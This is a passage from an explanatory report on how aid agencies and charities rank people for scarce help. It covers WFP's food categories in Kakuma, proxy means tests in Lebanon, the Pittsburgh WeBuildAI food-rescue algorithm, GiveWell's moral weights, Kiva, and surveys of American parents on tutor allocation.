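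People may well object to Togo's phone model, though settling the question would require asking people who were turned down. A family that fails a proxy means test can complain that the interviewer recorded the wrong type of roof, but hardly anyone could check or dispute a score based on their pattern of calls. People who share a phone or have no voter card may also struggle to be considered at all. But people in Niger preferred formulas to selection by neighbours they distrusted, and some Togolese might prefer a phone model for the same reason.

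### Ranking by need and ranking by benefit

Every method in these programmes ranks households by need. The proxy means tests and the phone model select for low spending, Niger's second formula selects for a shortage of food, and villagers choose the households that seem worst off to them. None of these methods predicts what a household will do with the money or how much its life will improve.

Ranking by spending may still come close to ranking by benefit, because an extra dollar usually does more for a person who has less. Alatas and colleagues calculated how much recipients would gain under several standard assumptions about how the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The average gain was the same for all three methods, so by this measure Indonesia lost no measurable benefit by letting villagers choose, and the meetings cost less to run.

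That calculation assumes that two equally poor households would benefit equally from the same sum. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer found that food stocks grew by 0.7 months' supply more among households selected by the proxy means test than among those selected by the committees, but there was no clear difference in how much their spending rose. They also cite a study in Malawi in which local leaders were worse at directing subsidies to the poor but could identify the people who would gain most from them. The neediest households may therefore be the ones that benefit most in some programmes but not in others.

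Indonesian villagers gave extra priority to widows and, in private, to people whose illness or lack of schooling made it hard to earn. A model that ranks households by income gains favours those that can work, so it might put many of the same people near the bottom. Nobody in these experiments proposed such a model to the villagers, but their own priorities suggest they would have objected to it.

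## Refugee rations in Kakuma and cash aid in Lebanon

Families in Kakuma, a refugee camp in the arid north-west of Kenya, lost food they had relied on for years, whereas the households passed over in Indonesia, Niger and Togo missed out on extra money. Kakuma and the neighbouring settlement of Kalobeyei have about 300,000 residents, most of them from South Sudan. Until August 2025 everyone there got the same ration. WFP then sorted households into four categories and gave food only to the two it considered most vulnerable.

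The categories ranked households by need, not by how much good a ration would do each one. Still, Kakuma is one of the clearest recent examples of people losing aid because of an explicit rule, and the refugees could compare that rule with the equal rations they had before.

### From equal rations to four categories

The plan predated the 2025 aid cuts. In April 2024 Kenya's government began registering refugees in a national database, which eventually covered 138,056 households. WFP planned to use the data on their circumstances to decide whom to prioritize (WFP, 2025). It hoped to start in May 2025 but didn't have the money.

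*The Ramifications of Aid Cuts on Refugee Lives*, a policy brief by Ikanda and Owiso, lists the signs of vulnerability that the agencies looked for, including recent arrival, a severely malnourished child, a disabled, chronically ill or elderly head of household, and many dependants with no income. According to the brief, the Kenyan government has admitted it lacked adequate economic data for the sorting and has promised a better database for a second phase.

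Some of the gaps came from the refugees themselves. *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees* (MacDonald, 2025) reports that many refused to take part in the survey or gave false answers because they had heard that it would force them to become Kenyan citizens. The rumour concerned the Shirika Plan, a government scheme to turn the camps into ordinary towns.

Meanwhile, WFP ran short of money. The United States had paid for roughly 70% of its work in the camp, according to Development and Cooperation's *Ending up in the last category means no food at all*. In May 2025 WFP announced that it would stop all cash payments from June and cut food to 28% of the recommended intake (allAfrica's *WFP Cuts Food Aid to Refugees in Kenya Amid Severe Funding Shortfall*). WFP's later reports give the lowest level as 32%, in July, while MacDonald gives 40% for both June and July.

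The table uses WFP's figures, which are percentages of its minimum food basket. The shares of households come from Development and Cooperation. The last column is a rough estimate of what each household would have received if WFP had divided the same aid equally, assuming families in every category were the same size.

| | Category 1: most vulnerable | Category 2: limited means | Category 3: partly self-reliant | Category 4: self-reliant | Equal shares |
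|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Kakuma households | 29% | 40% | 16% | 4% | |
| Ration in July 2025 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 40% | 20% | None | None | About 20% |
| December 2025 | 60% | 40% | 20%, in cash | None | About 37% |
| April 2026 | 80% | 60% | 20%, in cash | None | About 50% |

The other 11% of households had no category. In August, food reached 69% of the people in Kakuma, Kalobeyei and Dadaab (Kenya's other large group of camps) (WFP, 2025). Category 1's ration was worth about $8 per person a month and Category 2's about $4.

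At the end of September, new donations let WFP restore some cash for Category 3. MacDonald puts the payment at about $3.55 a month. By then Category 1 was getting 55% of the food basket and Category 2 35%, each with about $2.60 in cash.

Rations rose again in 2026, to 80% and 60%. WFP (2026) dates the increase to February, whereas WFP's *Kenya country strategic plan* (2026) dates it to April. Both say the money would last until September. Even so, 60% of refugees in the Kenyan camps faced a food crisis or worse early that year. In October a ship brought 48,000 tonnes of American wheat and rice, enough to feed hundreds of thousands of people well into 2027, according to Great Bend Post's *USDA-purchased wheat reaches Kakuma refugee camp* (2026).

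WFP has kept the categories in Kenya and is planning something similar in Malawi. The Dzaleka camp there has more than 65,000 refugees, and WFP will give $8 a month to each of the 35,000 it rates most vulnerable (allAfrica's *Funding Shortages Force WFP to Prioritise Food Assistance for Refugees in Malawi* (2026)). That covers half of their food needs. If WFP divided the same money equally among all the refugees, it would cover about 27% of each person's food needs.

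### Protests, deaths and appeals

Refugees had protested in May 2025, while rations were still equal. In late July, with the categories about to take effect, community leaders called for a boycott of schools and food distributions. A demonstration in Kalobeyei turned violent on 28 July, and refugees burned down a distribution centre there. Police killed at least two people during the protests, according to allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*. Joljol Yahya, a refugee and postgraduate student who has lived in Kakuma for more than a decade, writes that nobody has confirmed the number of dead.

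By early October the demonstrations had stopped. Refugee leaders told MacDonald that this was mainly because of the armed police at food distributions, and that many people no longer thought protest would change anything. The end of the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that refugees accepted the system. Some refugees left, and most of those returning to South Sudan came from Categories 3 and 4.

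Households could appeal, and WFP said it would hold an extra distribution in September for those moved to a more vulnerable category on review. But MacDonald found that even a successful appeal would leave a family without food for at least a month, and Yahya, who believes his own classification is wrong, says he found it hard to file a complaint with no income. In October WFP began a new survey to correct mistakes, especially in Category 3, and more people took part this time. By May 2026 WFP was helping to develop common measures of a household's progress that could trigger a change of category (WFP (2026)).

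WFP defends the categories as a way to ensure that limited resources "reach those with the greatest need first". Its funding in Kenya fell by 35% in 2025 while the number of refugees was rising. It also wants refugees to rely less on aid. Its *Kenya country strategic plan* (2025) says that extensive consultation with communities and refugee leaders informed the change. The *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025* attributes the unrest to misinformation, political interference and uncertainty about the cuts.

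Critics dispute much of this. Yahya writes that the agencies consulted refugees only after designing the system. Ikanda and Owiso say the agencies reduced aid without investing in the jobs and training meant to replace it. Refugees need permits to work or to leave the camp, and the land is too dry to farm.

### What refugees told researchers

An Oxford research team that had worked in Kakuma for nine years interviewed refugees after the change, and none of them, in any category, supported it. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," said Amina, a single mother of two. Category 1 was meant to protect single mothers, among others.

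The team's article in allAfrica omits how many people the team interviewed and how it chose them. Researchers who visit at the height of a hunger crisis may also hear most from the angriest people. The interviews show that some people in every category were opposed, but they don't show that everyone was.

MacDonald, a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 18 refugee leaders in May, in July, and in September and October. In July, before the categories took effect, many wanted equal shares even if this meant the aid ran out sooner. A few business owners, who already travelled regularly, welcomed the promise of freer movement for people in the upper categories.

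In the autumn, some leaders said people's mental health had improved slightly now that they understood how the system worked. One explained that uncertainty had caused a lot of anxiety, and that knowing what to expect was a relief even though conditions were still poor. This supports WFP's view that uncertainty contributed to the tension. It also suggests that a clear rule can reduce distress even if people don't approve of it, since nobody in this account had decided that the rule was fair. The return of cash for Category 3 and the end of the protests may also have helped.

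MacDonald describes the findings as preliminary. Eighteen leaders can't represent 300,000 people, and leaders may know more about the rules than their neighbours do, or have more contact with the agencies. The project also surveyed 300 people on each visit, but they were local Kenyans, not refugees.

In July the leaders mostly blamed the UN agencies and the Kenyan government for the cuts, although the United States had withdrawn most of the money. An agency that ranks people can therefore be blamed for a budget it did not choose, and so could an AI that did the ranking.

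### The cut, the mistakes and the ranking

A refugee who opposed the new system might have objected to the smaller budget, to mistakes in the sorting, or to the idea of giving some people more than others. These objections call for different remedies, and only the last would remain if WFP had accurate data.

The cut in food aid alone left thousands of children malnourished, and some died. Murphy, Barry-Jester and Otieno (2025), in *After Trump Officials Cut Food Aid to Kenya, Children Starved to Death*, describe a mother in Kakuma who lived on 630 calories a day for months, until she could no longer produce enough milk for her baby.

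The cut and the ranking took effect together, but we can roughly separate their effects using the table. Between July and August the average ration fell from 32% to about 20%. If rations had stayed equal, every household would have lost 12 percentage points. Households in Categories 3 and 4 lost all 32, so the ranking accounts for the other 20. Category 1 households gained 8 points despite the cut. Category 2, the largest group, received almost what it would have under equal shares.

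On these figures, people in Category 1 got twice as much food as they would have under equal shares, yet those the Oxford team interviewed still opposed the system, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. They may have thought it unjust. They may also have feared losing their category or being robbed by hungry neighbours, a risk leaders had warned MacDonald about in July.

The evidence of mistakes is strong. Leaders told MacDonald that some business owners were in Category 1, while some orphans and single mothers were in Categories 3 and 4. Dominic Longolol lost his job as an interpreter for the Kenya Red Cross, but his family is still in Category 4, according to Development and Cooperation. He said no one had explained the criteria.

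WFP's figures imply that many needy households lost their food. WFP reported in its annual report that 82% of refugee households depended entirely on aid, which leaves 18% with some other support. But 31% of people got no food in August. Even if WFP had cut off everyone with other support first, about 13% of the population would have depended entirely on aid and received no food. This estimate is approximate because the 82% refers to households and the 31% refers to people.

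The cuts also made the data outdated. Kakuma's shops depended on customers who spent WFP's cash payments, and one shopkeeper told the Oxford team that this spending had accounted for about 90% of his sales. A family could have been living off a shop when the government registered it in 2024, then lost that income in June 2025 because WFP stopped the payments. WFP was treating people as self-reliant because of income that its own aid had made possible.

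Better data could fix some of these errors, but it would not answer the calls for an equal "spoonful". Those calls resemble the answers of the prospective jurors who preferred a weaker cancer test for everyone to a better one for half the population. Yahya, a refugee who believes that WFP misclassified him, does not reject ranking in principle. He argues that categories could work if they captured people's needs accurately, and he wants regular reassessment, proper appeals and a role for refugees in designing the system.

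The strongest argument for ranking is that equal shares in August would have halved the food of people with disabilities and children living without adults. If Categories 3 and 4 really had other income, their rations would have done more good in Category 1.

The Oxford team argues that some errors did more harm than others. Almost everyone in Kakuma is poor, and families with slightly more are expected to share it, so feeding a household that could have managed without rations wastes little. Cutting off a household that can't manage may kill someone. This argument is about expected harm, so an agency with poor data could choose equal shares because they are likely to do the most good. The argument would be weaker if a fifth of a ration were too little to keep anyone healthy, because concentrating the food might then save more lives.

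### Sharing after the distribution

Recipients partly undid the ranking. Many people in Categories 1 and 2 shared food and cash with neighbours in Categories 3 and 4. MacDonald says this prevented immediate starvation but put more strain on already vulnerable households. Longolol's family lives on half of his mother's Category 2 ration. If everyone had pooled their food in August, each person would have had about 20% of a full ration, the same as under equal shares, so classifying people would have achieved nothing.

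Giving away food while hungry is stronger evidence of a person's values than what they say in an interview, though some people may have shared out of obligation or fear. Sharing also helps only those who know someone with food, so a person without relatives in Category 1 or 2 could be left with nothing.

The ranking itself made sharing riskier. Households that offered food could reveal their category, which the Oxford team says exposed them to stigma and insecurity. Development and Cooperation reports that people who used to pool resources hesitated because they feared losing their own rations.

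### Cash aid in Lebanon

In Lebanon, aid agencies have used a proxy means test to decide which households get cash. *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (de Soye and Saghir, 2026) draws on 12 focus groups about misinformation surrounding this aid, with 150 Lebanese and Syrian participants in four regions. It reports that false rumours arose mainly because people could not tell how the formula worked, although the researchers had expected social media to be the main source. Recipients and non-recipients alike thought the selection was inconsistent and seemed to depend on luck.

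They had some reason to think so. A 2022 evaluation found that the system rated around 90% of refugee households as severely vulnerable, so its ratings did little to distinguish between them. Suppose one family spends $2 a month less than its neighbour, and the formula's estimate for each is typically off by $15. If the errors are random, the formula will rank the poorer family as needier only about 54% of the time, which is barely better than chance, however well the agency explains it.

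Ground Truth Solutions, which surveys people affected by crises, has repeatedly found that communities believe aid often misses those who need it most, such as older people, people with disabilities and households headed by women. De Soye and Saghir summarise these surveys without giving percentages. They add that people may prefer to receive less if more people benefit, which fits what happened in Kakuma. But believing that aid misses the neediest is also a reason to want better ranking, so the surveys don't show that people reject ranking itself.

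In Lebanon, separate programmes for Lebanese citizens and for refugees encouraged a belief that aid favoured Syrians. A disability allowance open to people of every nationality did not raise the same concern. De Soye and Saghir see this as support for universal benefits, although Development Pathways, which published their article, also designed the allowance. Someone still has to decide who counts as disabled, but that criterion is easier to understand than a statistical score.

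The focus groups were not a representative sample, and nobody offered participants an alternative to the formula. In Niger, people who received nothing preferred formulas, but the alternative there was a committee of neighbours whom many distrusted. In Kakuma, the alternative was an equal ration that people had just lost. How people judge a formula seems to depend a lot on what they think would replace it.

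### How ranking becomes harsher as budgets shrink

Two papers from 2026 explain why people who tolerate a ranking in well-funded years may resent it more when money is short. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, with a system that reserves a fixed share of the budget for each category.

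Suppose a camp has 50 newly arrived families and 50 long-term residents. An agency rates 40 of the new families and 10 of the long-term residents as most vulnerable, and rates the other 50 families as less vulnerable. Each ration feeds one family, and if a category doesn't have enough rations, the agency draws lots within it. The table shows the percentage of each group that gets fed:

| Rations available | Strict ranking: new families / long-term residents | Fixed shares of 60% and 40%: new families / long-term residents |
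|---|---|---|
| 75 | 90% / 60% | 84% / 66% |
| 50 | 80% / 20% | 56% / 44% |
| 25 | 40% / 10% | 28% / 22% |

Under strict ranking, a cut from 75 rations to 50 raises the new families' advantage from 1.5 times to 4 times. With fixed shares, it stays at about 1.3 times. A further cut to 25 rations halves everyone's chances but leaves both ratios unchanged, so the advantage changes most when the budget stops reaching the lower category.

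With 50 rations, fixed shares leave 20 of the most vulnerable families hungry while 20 less vulnerable families eat. If the ratings are accurate, strict ranking gives the new families more because they need more.

Moon and Guha apply the comparison to shelter data from a large North American city, giving families priority over single adults for housing. Refugees there are more likely to be in families. With enough housing for 5% of people, strict ranking houses 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugees 26% more likely to get a home. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults reduces that advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha suggest that people experience the ratio between the two rates more than the difference. They cite ethnographic research but did not test this with people on a waiting list.

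Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, add that a more accurate ranking can widen the gap between groups. When help is very scarce, their model gives

D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

D is how many times more likely one group is to be selected than another, t is the score needed to get help, ρ is the accuracy of the ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is the difference between the groups' average levels of need. An inaccurate ranking selects people partly at random, which helps some members of the lower-scoring group get selected. As accuracy improves, that randomness disappears.

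In their simulation the groups differ by half a standard deviation. The bottom-right figures below are theirs, and the others follow from the same model:

| Share of people who get help | Inaccurate ranking (ρ = 0.2) | Perfect ranking (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 52% of one group, 48% of the other | 60% and 40% |
| One in 20 | 5.5% and 4.5% | 7.4% and 2.6% |

A wider gap can be fair. When Moon and colleagues ranked American breast cancer patients by their predicted risk of death, the top 5% included 8.8% of the Black patients and 4.5% of the white patients. Black patients had a higher average risk, so a less accurate ranking would have prioritized fewer of the people most likely to die.

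In Kakuma, better data or more accurate AI would answer one objection by putting fewer single mothers in the wrong category. But it could strengthen another, because the groups that ranked low would have even less chance of getting food.

Moon and colleagues suggest giving everyone within a broad band equal priority, and drawing lots if there isn't enough for the whole band. Kakuma already gave equal rations within broad bands, and many complaints were about which side of a boundary a family fell on. A lottery would remove some of those disputes. People in Lebanon resented a selection that looked like luck, but the agencies had presented it as a measure of need. An openly announced lottery might seem fairer.

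## Donated food and charitable giving

In Kakuma, Yahya complained that the agencies consulted refugees only after designing the ranking. 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, let some of the people involved build its ranking themselves. Shops, schools and caterers offer the charity surplus food, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and other non-profits. Dispatchers decide where each load goes, and on a busy day one dispatcher may have more than 100 to place. They often picked whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

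### How people's choices became an algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight employees of recipient organisations, six volunteers and six employees of donors. Nobody took part as a recipient of the food, because the researchers reasoned that recipients knew little about how the service worked, and because the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead.

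Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in their distance from the donor, the number of people they served, the poverty, income and access to fresh food in their area, and how recently and how often they had received donations. A computer then found the weights that best explained each person's answers. With only three factors and invented weights, someone's model might be:

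score = 3 × poverty + 2 × time since last donation − 4 × travel time

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 would score 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. A distant pantry in a poorer area, with values of 1, 0.25 and 0.75, would score 3 + 0.5 − 3 = 0.5, so this person's model would send the food to the nearby one. The method assumes people's judgements contain some random error, so it treats a choice between recipients with similar scores as close to a coin toss.

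Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor. Of the 15 who finished the study, 10 thought the learned model represented them better and five preferred their own rule. One man kept his rule even though the learned model predicted 90% of his later choices and his rule predicted 76%. He thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions.

One staff member's written rule favoured poor areas, but the model learned from her answers to paired questions put more weight on travel time. The questions had reminded her of real deliveries, and she chose the learned model because it matched what she thought was important in practice. An algorithm built from people's values may therefore produce different rankings depending on whether they are asked for principles or about cases.

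### How the models voted

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients and gives more points to those it ranks higher. On average, participants thought the charity's staff should have 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since there were only three staff members, each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each employee of a recipient organisation.

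This invented example assumes that everyone within a group agrees. With three recipients, first place earns two points per vote, second place one and third place none:

| | Staff (46 votes) | Recipient organisations (24) | Volunteers (19) | Donors (11) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 92 |
| Pantry at a medium distance | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 119 |
| Distant pantry in the poorest area | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 1st | 89 |

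The middle pantry wins, although only the volunteers put it first. This kind of voting favours options that most people find acceptable. In the real system, the top 12 recipients often included no group's first choice. A dispatcher would see those 12 and each group's ranking of them, then make the final decision.

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

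| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |

In the simulation, the algorithm sent food to somewhat poorer areas than the dispatchers did and spread it more evenly, without making volunteers drive further. But the task was easier for the algorithm, because dispatchers also had to find a recipient that answered the phone and agreed to take the delivery. The simulation did rule out recipients that were closed or could not take that type of food.

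The algorithm combined people's views on need, distance and turn-taking, but none of its factors predicted how much a carload of food would improve anyone's diet. That benefit could be small even in a poor area, where a pantry may already have more food than it can give away.

### Why participants called it fair

All the participants said including several groups made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy. One said it "should be the most fair that you could get". Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the choices so hard. Almost everyone was glad that a dispatcher would still make the final decision.

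One volunteer, however, called the algorithm fair because people had built it together, but trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. Publishing everyone's values can therefore make a procedure seem fairer while damaging trust in the people who run it.

Villagers in Indonesia were no happier when they ranked households at a meeting and a formula then chose from their list. The Pittsburgh participants may have been more satisfied because they set the formula itself. However, they were volunteers in a small study, their interviewers had designed the method, and none of them had gone without food because of the result. Their approval shows how taking part can affect participants, but it is weaker evidence about the people who eat the food, especially since British non-claimants misjudged what benefit claimants wanted even when they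 knew some claimants.

### What became of the Pittsburgh algorithm

412 Food Rescue now uses a simpler ranking tool called Suggested Nonprofits, from Food Rescue Hero, a non-profit software platform whose users distributed 43.5 million pounds of food in 2023. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* says that work with Min Kyung Lee, who led the earlier study, helped to identify the tool's factors. The tool removes sites that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or haven't had a donation recently. A dispatcher still chooses the recipient. The description doesn't mention personal models or votes.

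The tool also leaves out local food insecurity, because the data don't cover every area where the platform operates. Every participant in the earlier study wanted to favour places with more poverty and worse access to food. The new ranking still accounts for distance and taking turns, which they also cared about, but not for how poor a neighbourhood is.

The tool seems to spread donations more widely. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the quarter of sites that had received the fewest deliveries now receive twice as many as before its launch. Ridge works for the platform and doesn't say how much deliveries grew elsewhere. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also uses the participants' answers as research data, drawing on 45 choices from each of 19 people.

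### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, comes much closer to allocating aid by expected value. It recommends programmes to donors and makes grants according to how much good it expects each dollar to do. To compare programmes that save lives with those that raise incomes, it converts their results into a common unit using what it calls moral weights.

GiveWell (2025) measures benefits in units, where one unit is the value of doubling what one person can buy and use for a year. It values preventing a death at 84 units for a newborn, 127 for a child aged one to four, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3 units. Clubfoot, which twists the feet and makes walking painful, counts as losing 0.237 of a year of healthy life each year if it affects both feet, so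 preventing it for a year is worth 0.237 × 2.3, or about 0.55 units. GiveWell values preventing a lifetime of clubfoot at 30 units.

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives very rough estimates of what a $10,000 donation might achieve. Multiplying them by the current weights, and assuming that the children saved from malaria are aged one to four, gives:

| Result of $10,000 | Weight for each person | Total value |
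|---|---|---|
| 15 very poor people double their consumption for a year | 1 | 15 |
| Eight children have their clubfoot corrected | 30 | 240 |
| Two children do not die of malaria | 127 | 254 |

The two deaths prevented are an expected number, adjusted for children who would have received the medicine anyway. GiveWell's full models include effects that these figures leave out, such as the later earnings of children who avoid malaria.

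Malaria prevention beats cash by a wide margin here, and would still beat it unless saving a child was worth less than 7.5 units. Its lead over clubfoot treatment is much less secure because it depends on the exact weight GiveWell gives a young child's life, which no medical trial can settle. If GiveWell lowered that weight from 127 to 119 and changed nothing else, clubfoot treatment would come first.

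GiveWell calls its approach to moral weights "an incomplete work-in-progress", admits that it lacks a clear rationale, and reports that some of its own staff would choose very different weights. Donors can enter their own weights in a spreadsheet to see how the recommended charities compare, and those who still disagree can give elsewhere. The people the programmes serve can't change the weights or take their share of the budget to another evaluator.

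### What people in Ghana and Kenya preferred

Until 2019 GiveWell's weights came mainly from its staff, who knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help. GiveWell therefore paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight's *Measuring People's Preferences as a Case Study in Shifting Power* reports 1,820 respondents.

The survey used two methods. The first estimated the value of a statistical life from what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If someone would pay $20 to lower that risk by 1 in 1,000, the implied value is $20 × 1,000 = $20,000. But a very poor person may badly want the protection and not have $20 to spend, and small probabilities are hard to think about. In the second method, which *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* calls a policy choice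 experiment, respondents divided public money between cash transfers and programmes that save lives. This let them express a view about their community without paying for it themselves.

Respondents placed more value on saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell's staff had. They also valued young children's lives much more highly than adults' lives, whereas the staff had done the reverse. GiveWell combined these results with its other work and changed its weights:

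| | Early 2019, from staff | After the survey | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preventing a child's death | 48 | 100 | 127 at ages one to four |
| Preventing an adult's death | 85 | 100 | 86 at age 40 |

In the $10,000 example, malaria prevention would have been worth about six times as much as cash under the staff's weights, compared with about 17 times now. The survey therefore strengthened GiveWell's existing preference for saving lives. The weights are one reason GiveWell has funded few programmes aimed at raising incomes, and it says that doubling the value of consumption might lift some of them above its funding threshold.

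IDinsight suggests that using the survey of people in Ghana and Kenya may make GiveWell one of the world's most democratic private philanthropic foundations. But the people surveyed had limited influence. They favoured young children over adults, yet GiveWell at first gave both the same weight. Their answers were not detailed enough to set finer differences by age, so GiveWell based those on a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors. GiveWell acknowledges that these donors were not very diverse and had limited knowledge of recipients' lives.

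According to IDinsight's *Advancing the Measurement of Beneficiary Preferences Through Updated Methods*, a substantial share of respondents also rejected any trade between lives and cash, always choosing to save another life however many people would have received cash instead. These answers can't be converted into a moral weight, because no finite number fits them. They resemble the objection to Oregon's list, which was that enough capped teeth could outweigh a life. Taken literally, they would bar GiveWell from funding cash transfers as long as the money could save a life instead.

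IDinsight worries that people might behave differently if the choice were real. Someone who refuses to put a price on life in an interview may still spend a cash grant on a roof or school fees. The interview answer could still be sincere, since people may think a public programme should put survival first but spend their own money on other things. GiveWell is now reviewing evidence on how people and governments spend money, and in 2025 it paid IDinsight to test new survey methods.

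These surveys measure what people would prioritise, not whether they accept GiveWell making the decision. A respondent could agree with every weight and still object to an American organisation choosing between health and income for them.

### What donors do with effectiveness figures

Donors who use GiveWell have chosen to be guided by its calculations, but most people give differently. *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (Berman, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) found that figures on effectiveness had limited influence on which charity people chose, even when the figures were easy to compare. People often gave to a less effective charity because they cared more about its cause.

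The same experiments found that people relied much more on such figures when they chose financial investments or allocated aid on behalf of an organisation. People seem to treat their own donations partly as an expression of what they care about, but expect someone responsible for other people's money to look at results. A donor who ignores effectiveness figures may therefore still want an aid agency, or an AI working for one, to use them.

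*The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, a review by Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), divides the obstacles to effective giving into mistaken beliefs and competing motives. Donors often don't realise how much charities differ in effectiveness. Information can help correct that, but it does less to change the choices of someone who wants to support a cause close to home. Giving also affects a person's reputation, and people tend to think better of donors who act on their feelings than of donors who calculate. Someone who turns down a neighbour's appeal because malaria nets do more good may seem cold, even to people who agree with the reasoning.

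People might not judge an AI that way, because it has no reputation for kindness to protect. However, most respondents in the British liver survey thought AI would dehumanise healthcare, which suggests that people may object to the same coldness in a machine.

### Why Kiva's staff could not measure fairness

Software can also influence giving through what it shows donors. Kiva, an American non-profit, lets people lend $25 or more to borrowers whose photographs and stories appear on its website. It has lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers. Its algorithms recommend loans in search results and emails, so they affect who gets funded even though each lender makes the final choice.

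For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held workshops with nine Kiva employees to find out how the charity could tell whether its recommendations were fair. Each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular included how many lenders come back and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly complete. Nobody could say how to combine the indicators into an overall judgement, or predict how improving one would affect the others.

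Fairness was hard to judge partly because loans differ. If two borrowers post requests on the same day and one gets the money sooner, the reason might be bias, or it might be the size and risk of the loans. One employee wasn't sure that funding speed measured fairness at all. Another pointed out that treating different loans alike might be unfair. Employees also doubted that results alone were enough. A lender who hadn't understood the risk may feel cheated after losing money, even if the borrower has done well.

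More fundamentally, a change could help one group at another's expense. In an invented example, Kiva emails 100 past lenders. If the email shows the most appealing loans, 60 people lend $25 each, which raises $1,500. If half the loans shown are for borrowers whom lenders usually overlook, only 50 people lend, which raises $1,250, but $625 of that goes to borrowers who would otherwise have got nothing. These totals don't measure how much good the loans do. Kiva employees described the same conflict. One argued that keeping lenders engaged serves borrowers because more loans get funded, then added that Kiva can't do this without privileging some loans over others.

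Some Kiva employees were uneasy about making such choices for lenders. One asked how far Kiva wanted to go in "playing God" by telling people which loans had the most impact, and suggested letting lenders decide whether to search for themselves or have Kiva choose. But lenders who search for themselves still see the loans in some order, and another employee suspected that a large, clear picture of a smiling face attracts money. Leaving the choice to lenders may therefore favour borrowers with good photographs over those who need the loan most or would gain most from it.

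The workshops included no lenders or borrowers. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that they had no access to lenders' details and that reaching borrowers in dozens of countries would have been difficult. The employees spoke for both groups, as pantry workers in Pittsburgh had spoken for the people they fed.

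## Experiments on whether it matters that a machine decides

The real cases so far change several things at once. When Togo's government replaced surveys with a model based on phone data, it changed the decider, the data, the speed and the visibility of the decision. An experiment can describe the same shortage to everyone and vary only who or what decides. Researchers have run many of these, and the results conflict. Most of the experiments involve ranking by need, so they test reactions to a machine more than reactions to expected value.

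In a study published in AI & Society in 2026, more than 1,400 people judged five ways of allocating five kinds of goods and rated algorithms near the bottom. Much of the dislike was associated with a sense that algorithms are hard to understand. A large American survey had found nearly the reverse a year earlier.

### American parents and scarce tutors

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, analysed answers from 4,378 American parents in a nationally representative survey. Each parent read about a school district that couldn't afford a tutor for every student who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The researchers randomly assigned each parent one of four descriptions of the district's current method for choosing students. In each, the district was considering switching to an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth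 grade. Every method took account of family finances and school performance, so the methods differed mainly in who or what weighed these factors.

| Method the algorithm would replace | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer | Average rating (1 = old method definitely fairer, 5 = algorithm definitely fairer) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% | 3.57 |
| Simple rule, such as an income cut-off | 61% | 3.17 |
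| School counsellor's judgement | About 55% | About 3.1 |
| Requests from parents | About 55% | About 3.1 |

Participants preferred the algorithm in every comparison, but against counsellors and parents the average rating was barely above the neutral score of 3.

Parents also explained their choices in writing. Almost all of those who mentioned targeting wanted tutors to go to the students who needed them most, and they disliked the lottery because it might waste a tutor on someone who was doing fine. One wrote that the model "would select the students most likely to benefit", but it predicted who would struggle, not whom a tutor would help. Austria's jobseeker score also predicted outcomes rather than the benefit of help. Some of the parents' support for the algorithm may therefore have been support for ranking students by expected benefit, which was not one of their options.

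Parents were divided over whether a decision should draw on impersonal data or on someone who knows the child. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those who had not gone beyond high school. When the algorithm was compared with counsellors, the figures were 64% and 48%. Johnson and Zhang had expected the opposite, because earlier research shows that better-off parents are better at getting what they want from schools, so requests and counsellors' decisions tend to work against less educated parents.

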